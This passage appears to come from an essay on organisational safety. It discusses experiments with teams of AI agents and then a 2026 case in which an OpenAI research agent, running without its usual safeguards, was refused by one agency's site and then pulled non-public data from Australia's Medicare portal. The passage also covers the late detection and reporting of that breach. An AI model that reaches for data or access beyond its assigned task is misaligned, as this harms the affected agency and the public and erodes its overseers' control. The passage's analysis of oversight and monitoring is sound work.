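Researchers can repeat a project with AI agents as often as they like, changing one feature of the team, such as its chain of command, and reading every message. They could not do this with a historical case like the Challenger decision. These experiments show that dividing up the work can be enough to make a team neglect safety, even when no member has a career to protect. But the models learned from human writing and may be copying the habits of human offices, including habits that began with fear of a boss, so the results do not show that fear and ambition matter little among people.

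The experiments also cannot show that a safety lead would work as well in a human team, where the lead has a manager to please and needs the goodwill of the colleagues whose work she changes. The failure of mutual critique may not carry over either. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so a reviewer probably had the same blind spots as the author, whereas human reviewers can have different training. The gap ranges from 1 point to 59 among models from a single company, so we should be slow to assume any particular size for it among people. The results are more useful as a guide to what to try. For example, a company with many similar projects could give half of them, chosen at random, a named safety lead and compare the faults that reach customers.

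### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent had been assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then obtained some from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said the incident happened during internal training and evaluation.

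The government may also bear some responsibility. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the site's own code seemed to direct visitors to a place that required no login. If so, the breach was less of a hack, but OpenAI still needed to know what its agent was doing.

As far as the published accounts show, a single agent did this, so any diffusion of responsibility was among people. An expert quoted by Scimex about another OpenAI incident objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests the system developed its own motive. In that case, people had set the task and removed some of the restrictions. At OpenAI in June, too, somebody chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards, and somebody let it reach the open internet. The accounts do not name these people or say whether anyone was watching. The best time to stop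 the agent was when the first agency's site refused it. If the company's software had paused the run at that point, a person would have had to decide whether to continue.

OpenAI had a record of the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after its security team searched billions of old runs. Nobody can read that many transcripts, so blaming an engineer for missing this one in June would be unfair. Whoever decided to run more agents than the company could monitor is easier to blame. Uber similarly filmed its test drivers but seldom watched the recordings.

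People at OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August, but the company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Some General Motors staff had also wanted a full explanation before they took the ignition switch to the recall committee. Kwon conceded that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might have remained undiscovered without the email, so for those 29 days the Australians depended on someone at OpenAI to report it.

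Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome. But a company can report only the incidents it detects, and with billions of runs it will have to rely on other AI systems to detect most of them. For each group of runs, the company could name a person who receives the alerts, can stop the agents and must start the report. That person could not check every transcript, but could be expected to test the monitoring system, for example by planting a few fake breaches and counting how many it detects.
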